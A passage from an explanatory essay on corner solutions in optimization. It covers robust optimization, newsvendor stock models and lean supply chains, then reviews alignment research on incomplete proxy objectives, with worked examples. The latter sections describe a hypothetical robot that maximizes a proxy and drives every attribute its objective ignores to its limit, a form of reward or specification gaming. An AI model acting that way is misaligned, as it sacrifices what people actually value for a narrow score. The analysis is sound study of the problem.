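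Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then designed an antenna to withstand errors of 0.1%. Its unwanted response was 0.065 without errors and between 0.0653 and 0.0657 with them. Even with errors of 2%, it didn't exceed 0.0712. Accounting for errors worked because errors do more damage when weights are large, so the size of the weights now affected the result.

### How robust optimization works

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's method, robust optimization, starts with an uncertainty set, which contains all the values the data might take. If the baker thinks each butter figure could be wrong by up to 10%, the set contains values from 0.9 to 1.1 packets for a tray of bread and from 2.7 to 3.3 for a tray of cake.

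Next, each constraint must hold for every value in the uncertainty set. This seems to require infinitely many constraints, but the worst case is enough. The baker can't make negative amounts, so the worst case is that both products need as much butter as possible:

1.1x + 3.3y ≤ 6

The optimization problem with these worst-case constraints is called the robust counterpart, and the baker solves it like any other. If cake sells for twice as much as bread, the best plan is 3.27 trays of bread and 0.73 trays of cake. This plan earns 4.73 instead of 5, so protection reduces earnings by 5.5%.

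Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, who credit the idea to Soyster in 1973, explain that if every coefficient can vary within its own interval, the robust counterpart is also a linear program. It therefore has a best solution at a vertex whenever the theorem's conditions hold. This kind of robust optimization moves the corner inwards but does not remove it. The baker's new plan is the point where the oven limit meets the worst-case butter limit.

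According to Ben-Tal and colleagues, protecting solutions to the NETLIB problems against data errors of 0.1% made the objective worse by less than 1% in every problem. But MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization* notes that small adjustments can't always repair a fragile solution, and that it sometimes needs a completely different shape.

Protecting against larger errors worsens the objective more. Roos and den Hertog report that protecting against errors of 1% made the objective up to 10% worse in some of the problems. Sometimes no solution meets the constraints for every possible error. Suppose a mixture must weigh between 99 and 101 grams, but the scales can be wrong by 2%. No target weight is safe, because any target low enough to keep the mixture from exceeding 101 grams could leave it below 99.

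Roos and den Hertog argue that the method worsens the objective so much because it treats every constraint as unbreakable and protects each one separately, even if the worst cases can't all happen together. They propose limiting the expected total violation across all constraints instead. In some problems where full protection against 1% errors worsened the objective by more than 4%, their method removed over half of the violation and worsened the objective by only 0.1%.

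### A budget of uncertainty

Full protection assumes that every coefficient takes its worst value at once. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a less cautious uncertainty set, in which at most Γ of the coefficients in a constraint can take their worst values. They called Γ the budget of uncertainty. Setting Γ to 0 gives no protection, and setting it to the number of uncertain coefficients gives full protection.

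If the baker allows for an error in only one of the two butter figures, the best plan is 3.16 trays of bread and 0.84 of cake, which earns 4.84. Protection then costs 3.2% of earnings instead of 5.5%.

The budget is more useful when there are many coefficients, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose a factory has 100 units of material and makes equal amounts of 100 products. Each product is estimated to need one unit of material per item, but each estimate can be wrong by up to 10%, with every error in that range equally likely.

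| Budget, Γ | Output lost | Chance of running out, independent errors | Chance of running out, one shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 4% | 45% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.025% | 40% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |

If the errors are independent, giving up 2% of output reduces the chance of running out from 50% to 0.025%. But if all the errors have the same cause, such as damp material, giving up the same amount reduces the chance only to 40%. The protection from giving up so little output therefore depends heavily on the errors being independent.

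The budget also helps less when a plan uses few variables, as vertex solutions often do. With only five products, errors in the data have little chance to cancel out, and a strong guarantee may require a budget above five, which amounts to full protection.

### Overestimated investments

An investor's estimates of future returns are usually much less accurate than the data in an engineering problem. Suppose ten funds all have a true expected return of 5% a year, and the investor's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the objective is the estimated return and the only constraints are that the shares can't be negative and must add up to 100%, the best solution is a vertex, with all the money in the fund with the highest estimate. That estimate averages about 8.1% with ten funds and about 10% with 100, but the investor's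 expected return is 5% in both cases.

The optimizer favours whichever fund the investor has overestimated most. Adding more funds makes the plan look better without improving the real return.

The standard model of portfolio choice starts with the expected return and subtracts a penalty for risk, measured by the variance of the returns. The penalty gives the investor a reason to spread the money, but it doesn't always prevent extremes. Suppose two funds each have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points a year, their correlation is 0.95, and the penalty is 2.5 times the variance. If the investor expects the same return from both, the best split is half and half. If one estimate is a percentage point higher, all the money goes into that fund. If it is two points higher, the best portfolio puts 150% of the money into that fund and raises the extra 50% by selling the other short (borrowing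 its shares and selling them).

The two funds are nearly the same, so moving money between them adds little risk, and even a small difference in estimated returns outweighs the risk penalty. Errors of this size are normal. Even with 25 years of data, the standard error of the difference between the funds' average returns is about 1.3 points.

Robust optimization can help, but protecting against every error at once may leave the solution unchanged. Suppose an investor estimates returns of 8% for one fund and 7% for another, and either estimate could be up to three points too high. If both could be too high at once, the worst-case return of every mixture is three points below its estimate, so the best plan still puts everything into the first fund, which guarantees 5%. Under the less cautious assumption that only one could be too high, the best plan splits the money equally between the funds,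 which guarantees 6%.

Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that guarantees based on probability mean much to someone saving for a pension. A person who plays the lottery every week for decades can expect the results to average out, but a person saving for retirement gets only one outcome.

### Variables that nobody wrote down

Robust optimization protects against errors in quantities that the model contains, but not against leaving a variable out. As Ben-Tal and colleagues define it, the structure of the problem stays fixed and only the numbers vary, and decision makers are responsible for the consequences only when the true numbers are in the uncertainty set.

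Suppose the factory with a budget of 10 must allow for each unit of output costing up to 10% more than expected. Its robust plan is to make 9.09 units, run the machine at speed 3 and spend nothing on the park. If costs turn out as expected, 0.91 of the budget is left over, but the plan still spends none of it on the park. Similarly, allowing for errors in the nutritional data would not have stopped the computer from recommending bouillon cubes to Dantzig, because none of his constraints involved salt.

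Ben-Tal and Nemirovski optimized a truss, a frame of thin bars, to be as stiff as possible under one particular load. The optimization ignored stray loads, and one only 1% as large as the main load could deform the truss 17 times as much, by a standard measure of stiffness called compliance. When they redesigned the truss to withstand stray loads of up to 10% of the main one, it became only 0.24% less stiff under the main load.

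General safety margins can help with some unforeseen problems. Ben-Tal and colleagues note that engineers often make the parts of a railway bridge 30 to 50% thicker than their calculations require, to allow for inaccurate models and rare conditions. The extra thickness may also save the bridge from a load nobody considered, because that load acts on the same bars, but it won't protect fish in the river below from the builders' waste.

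## Are supply chains without spare stock a corner solution?

Spare parts in a factory, like the extra steel in a railway bridge, go unused on ordinary days but keep things going when something breaks. Managers call such reserves slack, which includes spare capacity as well as spare stock. According to the trade magazine Supply Chain Xchange, it became common after the pandemic to accuse companies of having cut their stocks below reasonable levels to save money. If the accusation is right, supply chains are a very large real example of Russell's claim.

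The critics blame lean production, which grew out of methods that the Toyota engineers Taiichi Ohno and Eiji Toyoda developed between 1948 and 1975. In a lean plant, each stage makes only what the next stage needs, when it needs it. Each box of parts carries a card, called a kanban. When workers use up the parts, the card goes back to the supplier as an order for another box, so the number of cards limits the number of boxes. Under just-in-time production, the part of the system that deals with stock, a company places small, frequent orders. According to BloombergQuint, many car parts reach the assembly plant only days or even hours before workers fit them. Ortiz (2023), in *Spread Too Thin*, cites surveys in which about 70% of manufacturers used lean methods.

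A spare part ties up money, takes up space and may go out of date. If a company minimizes only the cost of buying and storing parts, the best stock is zero, because every extra part raises that cost. Unmet demand is not part of this objective, so it rises to its upper limit, because reducing it costs money.

### The newsvendor model

No real company uses an objective that crude. In the standard model for choosing a stock level, a newspaper seller must order the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Let Cu be the cost of being one paper short, mainly the lost profit, and Co the cost of having one paper too many. Let F(Q) be the probability that demand is no higher than Q, the number of papers ordered.

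One more paper saves Cu if a customer wants it, which has probability 1 − F(Q), and wastes Co if nobody does. The net gain from ordering it is therefore

Cu × (1 − F(Q)) − Co × F(Q).

At the best order, the net gain is zero, which gives

F(Q) = Cu / (Cu + Co).

The right-hand side is called the critical ratio. The seller should order enough to meet the whole day's demand with exactly this probability.

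Suppose demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, and that each unsold paper costs $1.

| Cost of being one short | Critical ratio | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| $9 | 0.9 | 1,256 |
| $1 | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| $0.10 | 0.09 | 733 |
| $0.01 | 0.01 | 534 |
| $0 (left out) | 0 | 0 |

The order falls to zero only when the objective leaves out the cost of shortages. Even a shortage cost of one cent per paper keeps the order above 500, because the first few hundred papers are almost certain to sell. *Notes on the Newsvendor Model*, a set of university notes, proves the general result. Expected cost is convex in the order and its slope at zero is −Cu, so ordering the first paper always reduces expected cost if shortages cost anything.

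In this model, having no spare stock is also different from having no stock. When the two costs are equal, the best order is 1,000 papers, the same as average demand. The seller plans for no spare stock, but the order is still an interior solution. The same is true if demand is certain. A seller who knows that exactly 1,000 customers will come should order 1,000 papers, however much a shortage would cost. A planner who treats a forecast as exact will therefore cut spare stock to nothing, even if they account for the cost of shortages.

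The formula also applies to spare capacity. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Capacity Planning for Short Life Cycle Products* has an example in which demand averages 350 with a standard deviation of 100. With a critical ratio of 0.88, the best capacity is 469.

A manager might leave out Cu, the cost of a missed sale, because leftover papers can be counted but nobody records the customers who walked away. The seller who orders 1,256 papers has some left over on nine days out of ten, and about 266 on an average day. Yet at $9 per missed sale and $1 per leftover paper, cutting the order to 1,000 would raise the expected cost from $351 a day to $798, and cutting it to zero would raise it to $9,000.

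### When no buffer is the right answer

Holding no stock can also be best when the objective includes shortages. The proof in the notes assumes that demand is never zero. That is reasonable for newspapers but not for emergency stocks, which nobody needs in most years.

Suppose a car plant loses $1 million for every day it stops. A day's supply of seats costs $500,000, and keeping it in a warehouse costs a tenth of that each year, or $50,000. A spare day's supply is worth keeping only if the plant has more than a 5% chance of needing it in a given year. If the seat supplier fails in 4% of years, the first spare day saves $40,000 a year on average but costs $50,000 to keep. The best buffer is then zero, a true corner solution that accounts for all of the company's own costs.

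Chips are different because they are cheap. If a day's supply of one chip costs $10,000, keeping it in stock costs $1,000 a year, which is worthwhile if the chance of needing it that year is above 0.1%. Suppose the chip supplier also fails in 4% of years, and one failure in 40 lasts six months or more. The chance of needing the last day of a six-month stock is then 0.1% a year, so the plant should hold about six months of chips and no spare seats.

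The calculation counts only the company's losses. If each day of stoppage also costs workers and customers $500,000, the first spare day of seats saves $60,000 a year on average. That is more than it costs, but the company would still keep no spare seats.

### What lean firms gain and lose

Ortiz searched news reports and company filings for terms such as "lean manufacturing" and "zero inventory", and identified about 185 adopters of just-in-time production among about 2,500 listed manufacturers from 1971 to 2019. After adoption, firms held about 13% less stock relative to sales, and had about 9% higher sales and 7.5% higher sales per worker. Adopters also had steadier sales growth than other firms in the same sector and year. Ortiz expects more productive firms to adopt lean methods first, which probably explains some of these differences.

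The adopters still held stock worth about 9% of a year's sales on average, or 34 days of sales, compared with 14%, or 51 days, for other firms. So the typical lean manufacturer is not at the corner, although a firm with this much total stock could still have almost no reserve of some parts.

Lean firms suffered more when supplies ran short. When unfilled orders across the economy rose by 1% relative to new orders, other firms' sales fell by about 0.16%, and lean firms' sales fell by a further 0.05% to 0.08%. When bad weather struck the area around a supplier's headquarters, lean customers' sales fell by 8.6% more than other customers', and their employment by 6.6% more. The weather result is weaker than these figures suggest, because it comes from 172 firms, and a version with 349 firms and fewer statistical controls put the extra fall in sales at 2.5%, too small to distinguish from zero.

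Ortiz then built a model of the whole economy and fitted it twice, once to data from 1990 to 2019 and once to data from 1971 to 1989, when fewer firms were lean. The leaner economy has 8.8% higher profits and 7.8% higher output in normal times. He hit both economies with the same sudden rise in the cost of placing orders, large enough to shrink the leaner one by 2.2%, as much as the US economy shrank in 2020. The leaner economy's output fell about 1.7 percentage points more than the other's in the first year, and it lost more than twice as much output over the whole crisis. Ortiz puts the extra loss at slightly more than $300 billion.

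That is a heavy loss, but the leaner economy starts from a higher level and, on these figures, would still produce about 6% more than the other economy in the worst year. The case against lean production therefore has to be based on who bears the losses or on crises worse than 2020, not on total output in this model.

The size of the trade-off is also uncertain. In an earlier version of the paper, Ortiz (2022) compared the lean economy with one that had no just-in-time production. Firms were worth only 1.3% more in the lean economy, and the crisis was about 15% deeper rather than twice as bad. Firms in the model choose their stocks without considering a possible large shock, much as robust optimization gives no protection against errors outside the uncertainty set. But Ortiz found that the trade-off remained when he let firms partly anticipate the shock.

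### An earthquake, a chip shortage and two fires

The earthquake that struck north-east Japan in March 2011 gave economists an unusually clear test of how supply failures spread. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output. Using records of which firms traded with each other, Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) estimated that sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points at firms with a supplier in the disaster area, and by 2.8 points at those firms' own customers. They estimated that the disaster took 0.47 points off Japan's economic growth in the following year, and would have taken off only 0.21 points if firms in the disaster area had not traded with firms elsewhere.

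Carvalho and colleagues measured trading links, not stocks, so their results don't show how much of the damage larger stocks would have prevented. Growth also fell by 3.1 points at firms whose customers were in the disaster area, and larger stocks of parts would not have made up for lost sales.

*Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, a US Commerce Department report on the chip shortage that began in 2020, found that buyers' median stock of the chips that were hardest to get had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021. A plant with three to five days of chips would have to stop if a foreign chip factory closed for two or three weeks. The department's *Secretary Raimondo Announces Results of Request for Information on Semiconductor Supply Chain* adds that carmakers built nearly eight million fewer cars than expected in 2021, and that some analysts thought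 they had lost more than $210 billion in revenue as a result.

But the five-day figure is partly a result of the shortage. Buyers used up their 40 days of stock because they could not replace the chips they used, which is the situation a buffer is meant for. Demand for these chips was up to 17% higher than in 2019, and chip factories were already running at more than 90% of capacity. Larger stocks would have delayed the stoppages and given carmakers time to adjust, but would not have increased chip production.

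More recent stoppages show how much a supplier's failure can cost. According to ABC Money's *Ford F-150 supplier disruption hits Q3 wholesale numbers* (2026), two fires in late 2025 at an aluminium plant owned by Novelis, a Ford supplier, forced Ford to cut production of trucks and SUVs. Ford estimated that this could reduce its 2025 profit by as much as $2 billion. In 2026, an unrelated parts shortage stopped production of Ford's best-selling truck at two plants, one of which sent home roughly 3,500 to 4,000 workers.

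Whether Ford should have kept more aluminium depends on how often such fires happen. If one costs Ford $2 billion and happens every 20 years, a reserve that would prevent the whole loss is worth $100 million a year. Enough aluminium sheet for months of truck production is bulky and expensive, so it may be more like the seats in the example than the chips.

### The defence of lean production

Toyota, which invented just-in-time production, went into the chip shortage with more chips than its rivals. According to Shirouzu's Reuters article *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down*, the company took four months to restore normal production in Japan after the 2011 earthquake, and six months abroad. It estimated that the disaster might have affected its supply of more than 1,200 parts and materials, and listed 500 that needed protection. It then had suppliers hold two to six months of chips,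 depending on how long a new order took to arrive. Toyota pays for this by returning part of the price cuts it demands from suppliers each year.

In early 2021, Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford, Honda and others slowed or stopped some production for lack of chips, while Toyota raised its output and its profit forecast. A spokesman called Toyota's chip stockpile "a classic lean solution". That description is defensible because Toyota's system never aimed for zero stock at every point. The number of kanban cards limits stock to a level above zero, and managers lower that limit as they fix the problems that made the stock necessary. Low stock helps them find those problems, because a large pile of parts can hide an unreliable machine for months. The newsvendor model leaves out this benefit of low stock.

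Toyota also protects itself in ways that need no stock. Fortune (2021) describes a database of Toyota's suppliers and their suppliers, which cut the time it takes to locate the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours. Toyota buys some parts from more than one supplier. Planet Lean, a magazine for practitioners, reports that the company has also standardized parts and tried to make each region self-sufficient, aiming to respond to a disaster within two weeks. If Toyota can get a part from somewhere else in two weeks, it needs about two weeks of stock, not six months.

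These measures have limits. Asharq Al-Awsat reported in February 2021 that an earthquake had again disrupted Toyota's suppliers and that the company would partly halt 14 production lines for two to four days. A stock that lasts at most six months also could not outlast the chip shortage. Chip buyers told the Commerce Department in late 2021, more than a year after the shortage began, that they did not expect it to end within six months.

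Companies have also changed their stocks as conditions changed, which suggests an interior solution, since a variable at its limit usually stays there when costs change a little. US inventories fell for decades and then rose again. The Minneapolis Fed describes a model in which better technology lets firms hold less stock, while buying from China, mostly by sea, makes them hold more. Together, these account for 61% of the fall and 34% of the rise. Dunn and Leibovici (*Supply Chain Disruptions and Inventory Dynamics*, 2023) found that firms seemed to have moved away from just-in-time towards resilience, with high stocks of the materials they use in production.

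The Iran war has pushed companies to hold even more stock. *The Iran war has companies stockpiling like the Pentagon* (Occhino, 2026) reports that the Swiss packaging maker SIG built up €80 million of extra stock in half a year. In a survey by the standards body BSI, 81% of businesses were stockpiling or about to start.

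## When does optimizing an incomplete objective make things arbitrarily bad?

A newspaper seller whose objective leaves out unmet demand will order no papers, but can't lose more than the day's sales. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when an incomplete objective can do unlimited harm. Their model comes closer to a proof of Russell's claim than the linear programming theorem does, because it deals directly with variables the objective ignores.

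### The model

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, such as health, leisure and clean air. A state s gives each attribute a number, and the person's true utility, U(s), rises with every attribute.

The person can't change the world directly, so a robot does it. The robot maximizes a proxy objective, P(s), which depends on only J of the L attributes and increases with each of them. The other L − J attributes are the ignored variables.

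Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C rises with every attribute, so more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute i also has a lower limit, bᵢ. All three functions are continuous, meaning they have no jumps.

The robot starts in some state and moves through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the path, so their results apply to any algorithm that maximizes the proxy in this way.

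Their Theorem 1 is that if the robot settles at a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lower limit there. Suppose an ignored attribute were above its lower limit. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the robot would not have settled there.

Theorem 1 assumes that C rises with every attribute, so it covers ignored variables like the factory's park but not ones like the machine's speed or the paint. Russell says optimizers often push unconstrained variables to extremes. In the model they always do, but only because it leaves out variables like the speed and the paint.

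Ending at the lower limit isn't necessarily bad either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the best state for the person might have the same attributes at their limits.

### A small gain and an unlimited loss

Suppose there are four attributes, all starting at 0, and the constraint is

exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄) ≤ 4.

True utility is the sum of all four attributes, and the proxy is s₁ + s₂. Each exponential equals 1 at the start, so the starting state uses all the resources. It is also the best state for the person. Raising an attribute takes more resources the higher it already is, so equal amounts reach any given total with the fewest resources.

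By Theorem 1, the robot lowers s₃ and s₄ to their limit, b. It splits the freed resources equally between s₁ and s₂, which both end at log(2 − exp(b)).

| Lower limit | Each included attribute | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.490 | 0.980 | −1.02 |
| −5 | 0.690 | 1.380 | −8.62 |
| −10 | 0.693 | 1.386 | −18.61 |
| −100 | 0.693 | 1.386 | −198.61 |

The proxy can never exceed 2 log 2 (about 1.386). An attribute at −5 already uses only 0.007 of the four units of resources, so lowering the limit from −5 to −10 lets the proxy rise by only 0.007, while it lowers the person's utility by about 10. The robot makes this trade because the proxy leaves out the person's loss.

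### The compactness condition

Theorem 2 identifies the problems in which every incomplete proxy can do this. Its condition is that for every number u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. A compact set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. So among the states that the resources allow, those worth at least u to the person must all lie within some finite region. If you change the attributes far enough in any direction, you either run out of resources or reach a state worth less than u. The condition leaves out the lower limits.

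The exponential example meets this condition. No attribute can exceed log 4, or about 1.39, because its exponential can't exceed 4. If the four attributes add up to at least u, none can be below u − 4.16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if and only if, for any utility level u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute k that the proxy ignores, maximizing the proxy brings true utility down to u or less whenever k's lower limit is low enough.

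To see why the condition is sufficient, take u = −5 in the example. Among states worth at least −5 to the person, the highest proxy score is about 1.344, with s₃ and s₄ both at about −3.17. If s₃ and s₄ can go lower, the robot can reduce them slightly and get a higher score. Every state with a higher score is worth less than −5, so the robot must end in one of those. In general, compactness guarantees that there is a highest proxy score among the states worth at least u, and the robot can exceed it if an ignored attribute can go low enough.

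If the condition fails, some incomplete proxy is safe, at least on some optimization path. Neth gives a simple example with two attributes that satisfy x + y ≤ 5 and a true utility of x + 2y. Maximizing y is harmless, because each unit of x that the robot gives up allows one more unit of y, which gives the person twice as much utility. But maximizing x lowers utility by one point for every unit of y given up, however far y falls. So an incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm even when the condition fails, though every incomplete proxy is dangerous only when the condition holds.

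In Theorem 2, you first choose how bad an outcome you want, and the theorem then gives a lower limit that would allow it. This order matters because the loss is finite if the lower limits are fixed. In the example with a limit of −5, true utility never falls below −8.62. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell sometimes state the result more strongly, writing for instance that the robot's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit".

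### Sensitivity

Proposition 1 gives conditions that are easier to check than compactness. It uses the sensitivity of an attribute, which is

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

This is how much utility the person gains from a small amount of resources spent on attribute i. There are three conditions:

- Sensitivity never rises as the attribute increases, and eventually falls towards zero.
- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
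- Raising any attribute by one unit always costs at least some fixed minimum, η, which is above zero.

Together these imply compactness. As the robot moves resources from ignored attributes to included ones, the value to the person of each added unit falls towards zero, while each unit taken away is worth at least as much as the one before. Beyond some point every move makes the person worse off. Under the third condition, lowering an attribute never stops freeing resources, so only the lower limits can end the process.

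The exponential example has a sensitivity of exp(−sᵢ), which falls towards zero as required. But the example fails the third condition, because the cost of raising an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute falls. Proposition 1 therefore doesn't apply, although Theorem 2 does.

If each attribute costs exp(sᵢ) + sᵢ instead, and the total still can't exceed 4, the example meets all three conditions. With a lower limit of −5, the proxy reaches 3.34 and true utility falls to −6.66. With a limit of −10, the proxy reaches 4.55 and true utility falls to −15.45. The proxy can now grow without bound as the limit drops, because lowering the ignored attributes keeps freeing resources, but true utility still falls by far more than the proxy rises.

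### The content-recommendation example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their result with a website that ranks posts for its users. True utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy is ad revenue plus engagement quality. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of these four attributes to add up to at most 100.

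True utility is highest, at 20, when all four attributes are 5. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are both √50, or about 7.07, and diversity and well-being are both 0. True utility is then about 14.1.

In the paper's example, the site starts with high diversity and well-being, but the paper gives no figures. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, so that the squares add up to 100 and true utility is 16. As the ranking shifts attention towards revenue and engagement quality, true utility can rise to 20 and then fall to 14.1. This matches the reported pattern, in which utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. The paper also reports that the site ends up worse off than it began whichever two attributes the proxy includes. The same is true from this starting point, since every pair leads to 14.1.

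Attributing the loss to Theorem 2 is a mistake. The theorem requires resource use to rise with every attribute, but the square of a number rises with the number only when it is zero or more. Below zero, a lower value uses more attention, so a diversity of −3 uses as much as a diversity of 3. The robot therefore leaves diversity and well-being at 0 whether their lower limit is 0, −10 or −1,000, and true utility ends at 14.1 in each case.

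The loss can't be arbitrarily large, because no state that satisfies the constraint is worth less than −20. The feasible states form a ball, so the compactness condition holds, but the theorem's conclusion is false because C doesn't increase everywhere.

If the lower limits are 0, the proxy's best state is a corner solution, as Theorem 1 predicts. If they are negative, 0 is an interior value for diversity and well-being, just as 3 was for the speed of the factory's machine. The site may not end up worse off. For example, if revenue and engagement quality start at 0 and the other two at 7, true utility is 14 at the start and slightly higher at the end.

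### What the result depends on

The assumption that every attribute uses up resources is the strongest one, because the things people value often support each other. Users may leave a website when its community becomes hostile, and then the site earns nothing. Maximizing the proxy would then keep well-being at a moderate level, like the rest that the factory's planner gives its workers, but only while the site needed a community to earn money. The model assumes from the start that well-being only uses up resources, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a real system is to reach that situation.

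Ignored attributes must also be able to fall far enough. In Neth's example, happiness, x, and beauty, y, can't be negative and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y and the proxy is x alone. If both start at 2, maximizing happiness raises true utility from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty can't fall below 0. If both start at 3, maximizing happiness lowers true utility from 6 to about 4.25. The compactness condition holds in both cases.

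Many real attributes have natural lower limits. For example, a website can't be less diverse than one that shows everybody the same post. But a lower limit helps only if the outcome at that limit is tolerable. The number of people alive can't fall below zero, but reaching zero would be a catastrophe, so an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe doesn't need to assume that utility can fall without limit.

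Finally, the optimization has to run to the end or close to it. In the exponential example without lower limits, the robot's choices leave the person with at most the following true utility when the proxy reaches a given share of its cap.

| Share of the highest possible proxy | Best true utility still possible |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.38 |
| 90% | −2.77 |
| 99% | −7.19 |
| 99.9% | −11.78 |

The person loses more as the proxy rises from 90% to 99% of its cap than over the whole climb to 90%. Neth notes that the theorems don't establish how quickly the harm arrives, since they allow any route. Stopping the robot early would limit the damage here, and keeping the ignored attributes fixed would prevent it, but the person would have to know when to stop the robot or which attributes to keep fixed.

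Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest that people regularly revise the proxy to include the attributes with the highest sensitivity. In their model, this raises true utility as long as the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough. Neth objects that it requires measuring the things that were too hard to measure in the first place.

### Worse than before

Neth's second objection to compactness is that it rules out any utility function with a floor. Suppose true utility can't fall below 0. Then the set in Theorem 2 contains every state that the resources allow, including states with attributes as low as you like. This set is unbounded, so it isn't compact, even though maximizing a proxy can still make things much worse.

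Utility functions with a floor have to be excluded when asking whether things can get arbitrarily bad, because a floor makes that impossible. But most people would also want to know whether the proxy will leave them worse off than they are now. For this question, Neth proposes two conditions that apply with or without a floor.

Theorem 1 implies that maximizing the proxy puts every ignored attribute at its lower limit. Under Minimal Balance, every feasible state that maximizes true utility has at least one ignored attribute above its lower limit, so maximizing the proxy can't lead to the best state. Under Actual Balance, some ignored attribute is above its lower limit now, and every feasible state with that attribute at its limit is worse than the current state, so maximizing the proxy must make things worse.

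Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Theorem 1 already determines the final values of the ignored attributes, and the condition adds that those values are bad. The condition is still useful for deciding what to check. For example, if a university department counts publications, we would ask whether any number of papers could make up for research of no significance.

The condition is also stricter than necessary. Suppose the website starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a true utility of 16. If it loses all its diversity but divides its attention equally among the other three attributes, true utility rises to about 17.3. Diversity therefore doesn't meet the condition, and neither does well-being. Optimizing the proxy still makes the site worse off, because it drives both to 0 at once. It would be enough for every feasible state with all the ignored attributes at their limits to be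 worse than the starting state.

Neth also measures the loss in two ways. Ideal proxy loss compares the final state reached by maximizing the proxy with the best possible state, and is 5.9 for the website. Actual proxy loss compares that same final state with the starting state, and is 1.9. Ideal proxy loss is the most it would be worth giving up to find out what people really want and maximize that instead.

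### Including everything with the wrong weights

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy may not prevent bad outcomes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but trade those attributes off differently than people do. It calls a state optimizing if no attribute can increase without another decreasing. When the feasible set is bounded, it proves that some proxy of this kind leads to a state worth η or less exactly when some optimizing state is worth η or less.

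For the website, with lower limits of 0, the worst optimizing state puts all the attention into one attribute and has a utility of 10. There is therefore a proxy that rises with all four attributes but leads to a utility of 10, which is lower than the 14.1 that results from ignoring two of them.

An ordinary proxy can also do badly. If it is a weighted sum in which revenue counts ten times as much as each other attribute, revenue ends at 9.85 and the others at 0.99 each, for a true utility of 12.8. No attribute is at its lower limit, so this harm doesn't involve a corner solution.

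Including an attribute with a poor weight can be much safer than leaving it out. In the exponential example, suppose the proxy gives s₃ and s₄ one hundredth of the weight of the others. Even with no lower limits on the attributes, s₃ and s₄ end at about −3.92, and true utility ends at −6.48. If the proxy gave them no weight, the loss would be unlimited. Each tenfold cut in their weight below one hundredth lowers true utility by about another 4.6, so a proxy can still do great harm if its weights are wrong by many orders of magnitude.

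Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy can agree with people almost everywhere and still lead to the worst outcome. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. It rates three of them exactly as people do but gives its highest rating to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. They also prove that when states are continuous, a proxy can reach any level of agreement short of perfection and still peak at the worst state, which they show by adding a very thin spike there.

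These results show only what *can* happen. Cross and colleagues write that such a spike isn't particularly natural, and that they don't know how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy. To estimate that, they would need to know which proxies training tends to produce, which their model leaves out.

### How much information does a safe objective need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. They bound true reward between −1 and 1, so no outcome can be arbitrarily bad. They call a result catastrophic if its true reward falls below a chosen threshold, which can be no higher than what an agent could get without knowing anything about the world or people's preferences. A robot that knows nothing will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe, while a very capable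 robot that maximizes a random objective could do enormous damage.

They prove that a capable agent can stay above the threshold only if its proxy contains at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about people's preferences. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the threshold is above the reward from maximizing a random objective.

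Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a random objective almost always gives a reward close to zero (the reward's average plus half its standard deviation is 0.01). Then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes.

Marklund and colleagues believe the real requirement is far larger. They suggest that for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes because most of those outcomes will turn out to be impossible. Their conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extremely rare.

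The proof also requires that the value of one outcome give no information about the value of any other. Human preferences aren't like that. Someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next, and an agent can learn this from a few examples. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with the same value, but they still require the groups to be unrelated and leave more realistic patterns to future work.

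Patterns in what people value can make an objective much easier to write. In the exponential example, adding two weights, each wrong by a factor of 100, turned an unlimited loss into a limited one. Such rough weights were enough because more of each attribute is always better.

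## Do agents that act over many steps also end at corners?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot is scored only on the state it ends in. A thermostat or a game-playing program collects reward as it goes, and each choice changes the situation it faces next. Choosing the best way for such an agent to behave is still a linear program, so the vertex theorem applies. But the vertices are ways of behaving rather than states of the world, so an agent at a vertex can still leave the world in a moderate state.

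### Choosing a policy is a linear program

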